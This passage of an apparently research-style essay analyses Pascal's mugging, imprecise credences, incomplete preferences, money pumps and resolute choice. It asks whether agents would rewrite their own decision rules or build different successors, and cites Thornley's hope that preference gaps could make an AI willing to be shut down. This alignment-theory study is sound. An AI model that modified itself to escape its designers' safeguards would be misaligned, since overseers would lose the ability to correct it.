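Elga had considered and rejected several rules of this kind. Under one of them, the agent's credences narrow to fit what it does. After refusing bet A, it discards every credence in rain below 60 per cent, and so accepts B. Elga objects that putting on a rain poncho would then make someone confident that it will rain. With the mugger, narrowing would also force the agent to repeat its first, arbitrary choice. If it refused once, it would discard every credence above five in a trillion and have to refuse the next such offer. If it paid once, it would discard every credence below that and have to pay again.

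Alternatively, the agent could keep its credences unchanged and plan to accept B whenever it refuses A. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Taking B has the same consequences for her whether she has just refused A or was never offered it, so he thinks rationality cannot require her to take B in one case and not the other. In his view, a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors. Bradley and Steele (2014) answer in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler also argues, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga has not established his conclusion.

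Elga's objection has less force against an agent that is designing its successor. Sally needs a reason to stick to her plan once bet A is no longer available. The designer chooses before either bet is offered, when taking both is still possible and plainly better than taking neither, so it can build the restriction into its successor.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops the idea into a formal rule. At each point, the agent picks any acceptable plan that no other plan has strictly beaten earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain that it could foresee. The result holds for naive and sophisticated agents, including under uncertainty, although for naive agents it also requires that the chance of each event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

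These proofs assume precise credences, so any gaps in the agent's preferences come from its values. Imprecise credences raise a further difficulty because new information can create a gap. Take the bet from the previous section, which pays 100 units if a fair coin lands heads. The agent can sell it for 30 after learning whether "the coin landed heads" and "there is life on a distant planet" have the same truth value. Before the agent learns this, the bet is worth 50 under every credence function, so the agent rejects a plan to sell regardless of the answer. After either answer, the bet is worth between 20 and 80, depending on the function, so the agent may sell.

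The agent cannot solve this simply by ruling out a sale. A plan to sell after one answer and keep the bet after the other is worth between 25 and 55, so the permissive rule allows it. Whether the agent may sell after hearing that the two match therefore depends on what it would have done had they differed. To avoid the loss, the agent has to remember its whole plan, including the part for the answer it did not hear.

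### Would the agent complete its preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences would commit to completing them. Their example is a two-person committee that swaps one pizza for another only if both members prefer the new one. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can get stuck with mushroom even though both members prefer pepperoni.

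John and David can sign a contract before any offers arrive. It sets one probability that John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and another that David gives up his over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. If they choose the probabilities well, the committee ends up with anchovy as often as before, but sometimes gets pepperoni instead of mushroom. Both members gain, and the committee's preferences are now complete. Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous treatment.

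The functions in a permissive agent's set can serve as the committee. Suppose that tomorrow the agent will have either 4 units and a chance to swap them for the mugger's ticket, or a ticket and a chance to sell it for 5 units. Every function assigns each situation a probability of 1/2.

| Successor | If it has 4 units | If it has a ticket | Expected utility at a credence of zero | At one in a billion |
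|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps only if every function favours it | Keeps them | Keeps it | 2 | 502 |
| Values the ticket at 4.5 units | Buys | Sells | 2.5 | 502.5 |
| Maximiser with a credence of zero | Keeps them | Sells | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Maximiser with a credence of one in a billion | Buys | Keeps it | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent that vetoes every doubtful swap is half a unit worse off, under every probability function, than one that values the ticket at 4.5 units. If it expects to behave that way, the rule forbids it to stay as it is but permits it to become any of the other three. One of these never pays the mugger, one pays up to 1,000 units for his promise, and one pays up to 4.5.

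The argument assumes that the committee members agree about which offers will come, and Wentworth and Lorell say it might fail if they do not. An agent's probability functions may well differ on this. For instance, if honest muggers rarely buy tickets back, a function that assigns a higher probability to muggers being honest will also assign a lower probability to being able to sell a ticket back.

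Thornley, who hopes that gaps in an AI system's preferences could make it willing to be shut down, replied in the comments that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only a short-sighted agent with a veto rule. He suggested that the agent instead avoid any sequence of trades when another available sequence is at least as good by all its standards and better by one. He calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule that the philosopher Brian Weatherson proposed for agents with many probability functions. A committee that followed it would accept anchovy if it could foresee that pepperoni would come next.

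Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades will come next. Thornley replied that the agent can assign probabilities to future trades and compare the resulting gambles. That works for a choice the agent has yet to make, but only one of the situations in the table will arise. In each of them, if the agent declines the swap, what it was offered is not better than what it keeps. The loss appears only when the agent evaluates the whole policy in advance, as it would if it used Petersen's rule to choose a complete plan.

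Wentworth also objects to Petersen's rule. In his view, it only moves the completion of the agent's preferences to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen had already addressed a similar worry in the original article with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that does not show that it preferred the hay or that it was not free to choose the water. This is a fair point about what counts as a preference, but the worry about Pascal's mugging is about what the agent will do, and the plan it picks may involve paying the mugger.

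Petersen also proves a limit on how far unforeseen options can push an agent towards complete preferences. If the agent's options fall into groups, and it can compare options within a group but not between groups, its choice stays open between at least as many options as there are groups. The options in the mugger's offer do not divide this way, because the agent ranks both buying the ticket for 5 units and keeping everything above throwing 10 units away, but cannot rank buying the ticket against keeping everything.

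Thornley concedes that an agent following his rule may be indifferent to completing its preferences, since doing so need not lead to any behaviour it dislikes, and he calls this an unsolved problem. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the agent is under pressure to change, but a mugger can succeed even if the agent is merely permitted to become one that pays.

### Staying with the status quo

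*Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), by the economist Truman Bewley, offers a stricter rule. An agent with incomplete preferences gives up its status quo only for an alternative that is better under every function. Paying for the mugger's promise and giving in to his threat are both worse than refusing if the credence is zero, so the agent refuses in both cases. No version of the cautious or permissive rule considered so far guarantees both refusals.

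This agent escapes both of Gustafsson's pumps because it never buys the ticket or pays to end the dealings. Bewley points out that inertia also prevents intransitive choices. But the agent is certain to miss the gain from Elga's bets, since neither bet is better than the status quo under every function. It would bind itself in advance to take both bets if it could.

The choice of successors in the table is more awkward. The agent that vetoes every doubtful swap there follows Bewley's rule. It would accept the successor that values the ticket at 4.5 units, which is better under every credence function, but not the maximiser with a credence of zero, which is almost 500 units worse under the most trusting function. Every successor that improves on the agent under all its functions must sometimes buy the ticket. This does no harm if the change covers only the two situations, because the agent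 will hold a ticket no more often than before. But if the agent adopts the new valuation for good, it will pay the next mugger who asks for 4 units.

The rule also depends on what counts as the status quo. Suppose the mugger takes 5 units from the agent's account, leaves a ticket in their place, and offers a full refund. If the ticket is now the status quo, the agent accepts the refund only if 5 units are better than the ticket under every credence function. They are not, so it refuses and the mugger keeps the money.

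A sensible precaution would be to define the status quo as whatever the agent had before the mugger arrived. Whether the agent would adopt this definition depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. If it applies Bewley's rule to them and treats staying unchanged as the status quo, it would reject the new definition, because adopting it would lead the agent to accept the refund, which is 995 units worse than keeping the ticket if the credence is one in a billion. Likewise, an agent that already has the safer definition would keep it, because giving it up would leave the agent 5 units worse off if the credence is zero.

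If the agent exempts changes to itself from Bewley's rule and judges them by the permissive rule, it may adopt either definition. Even an agent that applies Bewley's rule to everything needs to know which future counts as unchanged. Suppose a scheduled update will turn the agent into a maximiser unless the agent cancels it. If letting the update run is the status quo, inertia favours becoming a maximiser. Bewley says that knowing an agent's preferences is not enough to predict its decisions. Here we would also need to know which option the agent, or somebody else, has made the default.

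### Which credence it ends up with

If the agent completes its preferences by settling on a single credence, it will pay the mugger's price of 5 units whenever that credence is above five in a trillion, which is very near the bottom of its range. At the midpoint, one in two billion, the ticket is worth 500 units. An agent that drew its credence uniformly at random from the range would refuse only one time in 200, or one time in 200,000 if the mugger promised 10¹⁵ units instead of a trillion.

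Elga objects to the midpoint for a different reason. He argues that evidence too vague to support a precise credence can hardly support a precise price. Yet if the agent's credence in a proposition runs from 10 to 80 per cent, a rule that uses the midpoint values a $100 bet on it at exactly $45.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, treats preferences as indeterminate when the agent's confidence in the relevant beliefs does not match the stakes. One of his two strategies for completing them relies only on beliefs the agent holds with enough confidence. That seems well suited to an offer with enormous stakes, but an agent confident only that the mugger's chance of delivering lies between zero and one in a billion still needs a way to choose within that range. It could use the cautious rule, but that would make it vulnerable to threats again.

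The offers an agent expects can also determine its credence. The successor that valued the ticket at 4.5 units was in effect using a credence of 4.5 in a trillion, which it derived from the prices of 4 and 5 units, not from evidence about muggers. Had the agent expected prices of 900 and 901 units, then by the same argument it would have valued the ticket at about 900. A mugger who could control which offers the agent expected could therefore influence how much it later paid him.

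## Whether resolute choice makes self-modification unnecessary

Agents with a threshold or imprecise credences often want to bind themselves because they expect to abandon a plan they now prefer. A resolute agent follows its plan without being bound to it, so it seems to get the benefit of binding. If that is right, it does not need to modify its decision rule.

### What following a plan saves

In the Independence Money Pump, an event with a probability of 0.002 gives the agent 100 units, which it may then swap for a 0.4 chance of 1,000. With a probability threshold of 0.001, a sophisticated agent pays 0.05 units for a ticket without the swap, for a net score of 0.15. A resolute agent doesn't pay, plans to turn down the swap, and scores 0.2. A successor bound to keep the 100 units would score no higher, so the resolute agent wouldn't pay anything to become that successor.

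The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the idea of resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* explains that McClennen's resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach by some series of choices, picks one it judges worth choosing, and then performs each step that leads there. It does not work backwards from what it would want at the last step.

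The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* traces the dispute to a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and each of its choices depends only on what can still happen. The post points out that carrying out one's plans is enough to stop a money pump, so an agent can safely violate Independence if it lets its choices depend on possibilities that can no longer happen.

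A resolute agent also has no reason to avoid free information. It can plan to ignore whatever it learns, so the information cannot make its best plan worse. The sophisticated agent with the cautious rule would give up as much as 20 units to avoid hearing whether a coin toss matched an unknown proposition, while a resolute agent with the same rule would give up nothing.

The post overstates two points. It describes sophisticated agents as immune to money pumps, but the sophisticated agent above pays 0.05 units for a ticket it could have kept for free. It also suggests that the most reflectively stable agents may be ones that violate Independence. A resolute agent with a threshold may have no reason to change itself in this pump, but an expected-utility maximiser has no reason to either, and it doesn't need to be resolute.

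Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that a competent agent can fall into these traps only if it decides on each offer separately. If so, money pumps support satisfying the axioms only for agents that make their decisions one at a time. He also discusses an objection from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thinks money pumps don't support even this conditional advice. Levi argues that the agent cannot choose its later actions when it receives the first offer, so it never picks an option that is worse than another available at that moment, and the money it loses is merely like a tax on its preferences.

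Rabinowicz replies that we can suppose the agent is able to settle the whole series at the start but doesn't. An agent that can rewrite itself is in roughly that position. If it can easily avoid the tax, it has a reason to do so, whether or not paying it would be irrational.

### Acting against a preference, or changing it

Gustafsson asks how the resolute agent can keep the 100 units once it can swap them for a gamble worth 400. If it still prefers the gamble, it acts against its own preference by keeping the units, which he considers irrational because its preferences are supposed to reflect everything it cares about. If adopting the plan has made it prefer the 100 units, it avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the pump was used to criticise, which does not defend those preferences.

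It is not obvious which of these McClennen meant. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz takes him to mean that the agent's commitment changes its later judgements about what is worth choosing. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz takes him to mean that the commitment takes precedence over the agent's preferences, but adds that he may have misunderstood McClennen.

A defender might say that the agent should follow its plan because doing so is better than never having adopted it. This is true at the first offer, where the plan scores 0.2 and paying the fee scores 0.15. Gustafsson answers that this comparison no longer applies once the event has happened, because the agent is then choosing between 100 units and a gamble that it prefers.

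He also argues that a plan that changes the agent's preferences is an additional option at the start and may have a cost. Suppose that revising its preferences costs the agent 0.06 units. Revising them and keeping the 100 units scores 0.14. Paying 0.05 for the ticket with no swap still scores 0.15, so the agent pays and is still money-pumped. The same applies to a plan that removes the agent's ability to deviate. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were separate options.

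Perhaps the agent cares about keeping to its plans, so that 100 units obtained by following the plan are worth more to it than the gamble. Something similar seems reasonable in an example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers to toss a coin. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother then prefers to give her the treat, even though the toss is over. Gustafsson's explanation is that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat unfairly is a different outcome from giving it to him fairly. It is harder to see what the agent in the pump could care about in this way. Its reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply, and Gustafsson sees no point in sticking to a plan just because one adopted it earlier.

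The resolute agent's best answer probably comes from McClennen. According to Rabinowicz, McClennen denied that an agent's earlier self can simply give orders to its later selves. He thought the later selves should comply if the plan is a reasonable compromise that benefits all of the selves. In the pump, both selves seem to benefit. If the earlier self expected the later one to swap, it would pay the fee, and the later self would have 99.95 units after the event instead of the 100 it has by cooperating.

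However, this benefit depends on someone selling the ticket with no swap attached. Otherwise, the earlier self cannot prevent the swap, and an uncooperative later self gets a gamble worth 400, so keeping the 100 units is a sacrifice.

An agent designing its successor can partly ignore this dispute. It scores a successor that will keep the 100 units at 0.2, however irrational that behaviour may look when the time comes. But an agent that changes its preferences by adopting a plan has modified itself, so resoluteness has not made self-modification unnecessary.

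### Plans an agent can trust itself to follow

Rabinowicz proposes a middle position he calls *wise choice*. The agent chooses the best plan among those it would carry out if it adopted them. An agent with strong self-control has more plans to choose from, while one that cannot influence its later choices will often do the same as a sophisticated agent.

On this view, resoluteness is a useful ability that rationality doesn't require. Agents have it to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones. Rabinowicz compares an agent that lacks it to a couple who share their savings but spend them separately. If they disagree about what to buy, a clever trader can exploit them, although neither has done anything foolish. He also rejects the idea that following a plan is just one decision made at the start, because a resolute agent could deviate at every step.

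We can extend his idea to an agent that only partly trusts itself. Suppose it gives itself a 90 per cent chance of sticking to its plan and keeping the 100 units. Its chance of ending up with them is then 0.0018, and it ignores the tiny chance of winning 1,000 after a lapse, so the plan scores 0.18. Being bound would still score 0.2, so the agent would give up to 0.02 units to bind itself. If it put its chance of sticking to the plan below 75 per cent, the plan would score below 0.15, and it would buy the ticket with no swap.

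Resoluteness therefore makes self-modification unnecessary only for an agent that is sure of its resolve. For any other agent, it reduces how much is worth giving up to self-modify. An agent that can edit itself might also do so to strengthen its self-control, which would still be self-modification but would leave its preferences unchanged.

### Bound, resolute or changed

An agent that keeps the 100 units may be bound by a commitment, resolutely following a plan, or acting on altered preferences. We could not tell which from this one choice, but we could by offering to release the agent from its commitment or by giving it the same choice outside its plan.

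| Agent | What it now prefers | If someone offers to release it | If it faces the same choice outside the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | The gamble | Would pay up to 300 units | Takes the gamble |
| Resolute, against its preference | The gamble | Is already free to swap, but doesn't | Takes the gamble |
| Changed | The 100 units | Has no use for the offer | Depends on how far the change went |

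The bound agent preserves the original rule most fully. It still takes whichever option its threshold rule favours, but it has fewer choices to make.

The resolute agent used the same rule to choose its plan, and the rule still determines what the agent wants at each moment, but no longer what it does. The rule survives as a way to rank plans, which makes this agent very similar to Armstrong's anti-Pascaline agent.

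The original rule has survived only if the change was narrow. The agent might have made an exception for this one ticket and kept its threshold for everything else. Or it might have replaced the threshold with a utility function capped at 200, so that a 0.4 chance of 1,000 is worth only 80 and it prefers the 100 units. Either successor would refuse to give up 5 units for a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion. If the agent had kept the threshold and made utility rise more steeply above a trillion, the mugger would still gain nothing from the change. But a successor with neither a threshold nor a cap might pay him.

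### Policies that rule out only the losses

An agent might want a less demanding policy than following every plan, and Kosonen considers three. The first is *Self-Regulation*, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed for agents with circular preferences. Under this policy, the agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would not pick if it could choose directly among all the outcomes.

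Kosonen adapts this to cases involving chance by applying it to plans. The agent in the pump has three.

- It can keep its ticket and the 100 units, which scores 0.2.
- It can pay the fee, which scores 0.15.
- It can keep its ticket and then swap, which scores 0.

The agent would choose to keep the 100 units. But if it declines the fee, it will go on to swap, and if it pays the fee, it gets a plan it likes less than keeping them for free. Every option leads to a plan it would not have picked, so Self-Regulation gives it no guidance.

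*Avoid Exploitable Plans* only forbids choosing an option that may lead the agent to pay for a plan it could keep for free. The agent therefore refuses to pay the fee. It still swaps later, because by then it isn't paying for something it could have had for free. In the negative version of the pump, the agent had wanted to commit itself to a gamble that might lose it a million units. Under this policy, it keeps its right to exchange the gamble for nothing and uses it, so it avoids the worst result there too.

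Kosonen shows that this agent may still pay too much. Suppose it starts with a 0.0008 chance of 1,000 units, which it scores at 0. It can trade this for a 0.002 chance of 100 units, at a price of 0.05 if it can swap later or 0.10 if it can't. If it paid 0.05, it would later swap and end up 0.05 units worse off than it began, so it pays 0.10 instead, an option it scores at 0.10. It could have had the same chance of 100 units for half the price, but because it didn't start with that chance, it hasn't paid for something it could have kept.

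*Avoid Dominated Plans* closes this gap by forbidding any choice that may lead the agent to pay more for a plan it could get for less. The agent then refuses both tickets and keeps its original prospect. Kosonen finds the policy hard to justify, because the agent avoids a plan that scores 0.10 and ends up with one that scores 0. If overpaying is a mistake by the agent's own standard, ending up with something it likes even less is surely a mistake too.

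A small change in the odds also defeats this policy. In the original pump, suppose that the ticket with no swap wins with a probability of 0.002000001 instead of 0.002. It is no longer the same ticket at a higher price, so the policy allows the agent to buy it. The agent pays 0.05 units, although the improvement in its odds is worth only a ten-millionth of a unit. (Kosonen makes the odds slightly lower, which must be a slip, since she goes on to describe the agent as paying for a slight increase.)

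None of these policies removes the motive for self-modification. An agent that follows Avoid Exploitable Plans expects to swap, so it values its future at 0. It would gladly accept a free device that bound it to keep the 100 units, and its policy only stops it from paying for one.

Armstrong's "unlosing" agent instead consults its record of past choices to avoid completing a losing sequence. Suppose it starts with a 0.0008 chance of 1,000 units and pays 0.05 units to exchange this for a 0.002 chance of 100. If it wins the 100, its threshold rule favors swapping them for a 0.4 chance of 1,000. It declines because the whole sequence would then amount to its original 0.0008 chance of 1,000, minus the fee. It would have made the swap if it had been given the 100 units for free.

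This is open to Gustafsson's complaint about sunk costs, because the agent faces the same two options in both cases and only what it has already paid differs. A record of past choices also doesn't help when the loss comes first. In the pump with the fee, the sophisticated agent pays at the first offer, when its record is empty. The unlosing agent could treat a single bad purchase as a losing sequence and refuse to make it. It would then swap later, just as under Avoid Exploitable Plans.

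The unlosing agent has one clear advantage over the resolute agent. It departs from its preferences only to prevent a loss, so it will not carry out a disastrous plan merely because it had adopted the plan.

### Resoluteness with a threshold

Kosonen argues that a threshold and resolute choice are a particularly bad combination. In the negative version of the pump, suppose the agent has a 0.49 chance of losing a million units from the gamble and otherwise gains 1 unit. The agent may give up the gamble and receive nothing instead.

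Beforehand, the agent has only a 0.002 chance of facing the gamble, so its chance of losing a million units is 0.00098, which it ignores. Its chance of gaining 1 unit is 0.00102, which it counts. By its rule, the best plan is therefore to accept the gamble. A resolute agent that then faces the gamble will follow this plan and accept a 49% chance of losing a million units, although it could walk away.

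Resoluteness can make things worse. An agent without resolve would bind itself to the same gamble if it could, but it often has no device for doing so. It will then exchange the gamble when the time comes, and be better off for its weak will. A resolute agent will keep the gamble even without a device. Similarly, it doesn't have to disconnect its smoke alarm at bedtime. It can leave the alarm on, hear it, believe that there is a 0.4 chance of a fatal fire, and stay in bed as planned.

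McClennen's idea of a compromise might prevent this. If nobody is selling a way to remove the exchange, keeping the gamble raises the earlier self's score by a tiny fraction of a unit and makes the later self lose about 490,000 units in expectation, which no later self would call reasonable. But if the resolute agent may abandon a plan whenever a later self would lose too much, it needs a further rule for how much is too much, and its earlier self will again want to bind it.

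Kosonen allows that people who reject Independence for other reasons might still escape money pumps by being resolute. For example, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends Allais preferences, which violate Independence. Someone with those preferences who sticks to a plan may give up a certain $2,400 for a 33/34 chance of $2,500, which is at most slightly reckless.

Under some versions of the threshold, an agent that ignores unlikely states can prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. This is a further difficulty for a resolute agent, which needs a plan worth following. Rabinowicz calls such a circle *benign* if the agent can still make a rational choice from the whole set, and *vicious* if it can't. The earlier example with three options was benign, because the agent picked *B* when it considered all three in dividing up the states. A resolute agent could settle on *B* and turn down every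 later trade. In a vicious circle, it would have no such plan, because it couldn't rationally choose any of the options.

### Resoluteness with imprecise credences

Resolute choice suits the cautious rule better than it suits a threshold. In the coin example, the cautious agent plans to keep a bet worth 50 units, and after hearing the news it turns down an offer of 30 for the bet, whose lowest expected utility is now 20. At that moment it acts against its preference, just as an agent with a threshold might. But its plan as a whole takes every outcome into account and is worth 50 under every probability function in its set. The threshold agent's plan to keep the disastrous gamble has an ordinary expected utility of about −980, and it looks good only because the threshold ignores the small chance of disaster.

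Resolute choice also protects the cautious agent from a mugger who tries to frighten it with confusing news. Suppose he will reveal whether "the mugger is honest" has the same truth value as some unrelated proposition. If the agent would refuse his threat before hearing this, it can plan to refuse no matter what he reveals. Resolute choice doesn't help against a simple threat, because the agent's best plan is already to pay.

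An agent with the permissive rule needs even less resolve. Under the *Conservative Approach*, which Gustafsson describes and attributes to Rabinowicz, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. It never acts against its preferences and doesn't have to change them.

Suppose this agent plans to buy the mugger's ticket for 5 units and keep it. When the mugger offers to buy it back for 4, the agent has no preference between the ticket and the money, so it follows its plan and keeps the ticket. In the longer pump, it plans to decline all four offers. At the last one, it doesn't prefer buying the ticket for 6 units to keeping everything, so it declines. It can predict this at the start, so it has no reason to pay 1 unit to end the dealings. It can also collect the certain $5 from Elga's two bets by planning to take both.

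Gustafsson objects that nothing requires the agent to be conservative. At the last offer in the longer pump, the only thing wrong with buying the ticket for 6 units is that the agent could have bought it for 5, and that chance has gone. He sees nothing irrational in an agent changing its mind when it has no preference either way. This is a good objection to conservatism as a rule of rationality, but an agent can still be conservative by habit. An agent that reliably has this habit loses nothing in either pump, so neither pump gives it a reason to bind itself.

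But the habit does not make the permissive agent reflectively stable. The agent may adopt a plan that includes turning itself into a maximiser, and if it decides to pay the mugger, being conservative will only help it follow through.

### Why a bounded agent hardly needs it

An agent with bounded utility and a single probability function usually doesn't need resolute choice, because it will still want to take each step of its best plan when it gets there. It would act the same way whether it was following the plan or choosing afresh, so it would gain nothing by binding itself in advance. Gustafsson's dilemma doesn't arise in these cases because the agent's plan and preferences agree.

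In some cases, even a bounded maximiser would gain from binding itself. In counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, its expected utility before the coin toss is higher if it is an agent that will hand over the $10 when asked. A resolute agent would hand over the money without modifying itself. Eve, who loses her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces of apple, might likewise plan to stop after a million.

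Gustafsson considers a similar case, in which a trader keeps offering an agent more money but takes back all of it, and a little extra, if the agent never stops accepting. He doubts that a plan to stop at some large number would work. The agent chose the number arbitrarily, so on reaching it the agent has no reason to care about it and would prefer to go on. Eve has the same problem at her millionth piece, because the next one is still worth having and taking it will not, by itself, make her lose the Garden.

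## Committing in advance to refuse or to pay the mugger

So far we have assumed that the number of muggers does not depend on what the agent does. But muggers choose their victims, and they would presumably make more visits to an agent that pays than to one that refuses. An agent might therefore gain by committing to refuse before anyone makes it an offer, even if it would also gain by paying the mugger in front of it.

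Mowshowitz (2017), in *Pascal's Muggle Pays*, argues that how we respond to strangers who claim magic powers affects how many of them turn up. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and if people also gave in to bananas, robbers would carry those instead. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that such a stranger is telling the truth is far higher than five in a googolplex, so paying five dollars to save a googolplex of lives looks like an excellent bet. He still refuses, because he evaluates his overall policy for responding to such strangers rather than the single payment.

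### Ten thousand frauds

Suppose that *F* frauds will visit the agent, and that there is a small chance *q* that one honest mugger will come too. Each visitor asks for *c* units and promises *V*, and the agent cannot tell the honest one from the rest. Refusing everyone is worth 0. Paying everyone is worth

*qV* − *c*(*F* + *q*).

As before, let *c* be 5, *q* one in a billion and *V* a trillion. One fraud comes if muggers expect the agent to refuse, and 10,000 come if they expect it to pay.

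| What muggers expect | Frauds | Chance that a given offer is honest | Value of paying everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | One in a billion | 995 |
| Payment | 10,000 | One in 10 trillion | −49,000 |

The agent can get the 995 only by paying when muggers expect it to refuse. If they predict it correctly, refusing yields 0 and paying yields −49,000, so it does better to refuse. It may need to commit to refusing in advance, because when a lone mugger does appear, paying him still looks worth 995. Even an unbounded maximiser would make this commitment, for the same reason that it would commit to paying in counterfactual mugging. It had no such reason when it expected ten offers whatever it did.

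An agent that takes the number of muggers into account when valuing each offer has less need to commit in advance. If there are 10,000 muggers, each offer is worth only 0.1 units, so the agent refuses them all. Frauds can profit until there are about 200 muggers, when each offer is worth the 5 units it costs and the agent neither gains nor loses by paying.

Refusing everyone may not be the best policy. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggests that someone worried about attracting frauds could pay unless a mugger asks for too much or too many muggers have already come. Suppose the agent pays only the first mugger, and nine frauds compete for the 5 units. The honest mugger, if he comes, has a one-in-ten chance of being first. The payment is then worth 100 units in expectation, for an expected net gain of 95.

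### A larger promise

Paying everyone is better than refusing whenever *V* is greater than about *cF*/*q*, which is 50 trillion units with 10,000 frauds. If the honest mugger would deliver 10¹⁵ units, paying everyone would be worth about 950,000 units, and the unbounded maximiser would bind itself to pay, even though it would pay the frauds too. With a million frauds, *V* would have to exceed about 5 × 10¹⁵. If *q* stays the same as *V* grows, as it did for Bostrom's Pascal, no finite number of frauds makes refusing better for every *V*.

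Another commenter objects to Mowshowitz that frauds do only ordinary, real-world harm, which the tiny chance of an honest mugger vastly outweighs for someone with unbounded utility. The commenter adds that the agent can't escape by paying only for promises above 50 trillion, since a fraud can just as easily name a larger number.

In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is preying on people with unbounded utility. Pascal calls this good news, because he expects a further gain from every visit by the gang. He agrees to bind himself to a plan, but the plan he chooses is to accept every offer worth more than his wallet.

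Arnauld then asks whether Pascal might misjudge the muggers. Suppose half of them have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal's guesses about which is which are no better than chance. Each mugger promises enough to make his offer worth one and a half wallets by Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the offer is worth only about 0.75 wallets by his present credences, so he should plan to refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the offer worth about 7,500 wallets by those same credences, so he should plan to pay.

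Pascal finds it bizarre that he should pay only the muggers who strike him as especially untrustworthy. If he tends to overestimate small probabilities, he should resist more tempting offers, but the correction is always finite, so he should still accept some extreme offers. Russell's gang doesn't grow when Pascal decides to pay. If it did, his costs would be higher, but a large enough promised reward would still outweigh them.

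### When committing to refuse is worthwhile

The commitment is useful only if frauds respond to the agent's policy, and one of Mowshowitz's readers doubts that they would. He argues that even if he published an article saying he would pay, probably no one who read it would both want to cheat him out of five dollars and be able to reach him for less than that. If a reputation for paying attracted only ten frauds, the agent would lose 50 units to them and still be about 950 ahead.

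This argument holds only if a reputation for paying attracts honest muggers less strongly than it attracts frauds. If it attracted both in proportion, each of 10,000 offers would still have a one-in-a-billion chance of being honest. Paying them all would then be worth nearly 10 million units in expectation, and the agent would benefit from advertising that it pays.

The expected total from honest muggers, counting promises of every size, must also be finite. If this total is *M*, refusing is better once the frauds would take more than *M*. Mowshowitz in effect assumes a small *M* when he replies to the objection about vast payoffs. He suggests that, before any mugger appears, people together can reasonably expect to save at most one life each by paying. He adds that his decision is linked to those of similar people elsewhere, perhaps including people in the mugger's own world. If people there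 had spent their time cheating one another with such stories, they might never have built the technology an honest mugger would need.

Hiller and Hasan's unspoken rewards for keeping the wallet could have a similar effect. If these rewards cancelled *M* entirely, a single fraud would make refusal the better policy. But anyone who accepts that argument, or Mowshowitz's limit of one life each, already has much less reason to pay, so the commitment adds only modestly to a reply about probabilities.

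A credence that falls steeply as the promise grows can keep *M* finite, but a mugger may be able to exploit the steepness. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a mugger who asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of asking for $20 once. Each promise is smaller and therefore more believable, so an agent that would refuse the single $20 demand may still pay the $20 a penny at a time.

Mowshowitz would also make an exception and pay if the stranger first opened a rift in the sky, because the display must have cost more than five dollars and a fraud would gain nothing by it. In the model, *F* falls to zero if the agent commits to paying only after such a display. The agent keeps the full expected gain of 1,000 units, provided an honest mugger would be willing to produce the display. This seems a better commitment than refusing regardless of the evidence.

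### Armstrong and Christiano on a reputation for paying

In the discussion of *Anti-Pascaline agent*, Armstrong said that one reason to want to reject the mugger, even with unbounded utility, was "the immense potential damage of being known to be Pascal muggable". Christiano replied that unbounded utility does not literally make anyone pay a mugger, because there are much better ways to pursue vast payoffs.

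On this view, the agent needs no commitment because it has a better use for its 5 units. If spending them on research had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a trillion units, the research would have an expected value of a million units, against 1,000 for a lone mugger's offer. The agent would refuse him even if there were no other muggers. But it would still be spending its resources on a very unlikely prize, and the mugger could outbid the research by promising more than 10¹⁵ units.

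Armstrong asked why the world should be so convenient that a better route always exists. Christiano answered that, without one, the agent would have to be certain that nothing else in the future of the universe could match the mugger's promise, yet be less certain that he was lying. Christiano thought paying might well be right for an agent in that odd position. Someone in the thread replied that such near-certainty isn't unreasonable if the promise is large enough, such as the highest number that an AI built from all the matter within reach could define.

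Christiano also questioned whether a reputation for paying could harm us, since people don't pay. According to another comment, such a reputation would attract mugging attempts, but people who never pay cannot acquire it. That is a fair answer for humans, but less reassuring for an artificial agent that does pay, like the one Yudkowsky worried about in *Pascal's Mugging*.

### Three defences and a commitment to pay

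The defences respond differently to repeated offers, and it matters whether more offers raise the chance of meeting an honest mugger. In the table, every mugger promises a trillion units for 5, and the agent can afford to pay them all. In the middle column, the chance that at least one mugger is honest stays at one in a billion however many offers there are. In the last column, each offer has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being honest.

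| Agent | One offer | 10,000 offers, at most one of them honest | 10,000 independent offers |
|---|---|---|---|
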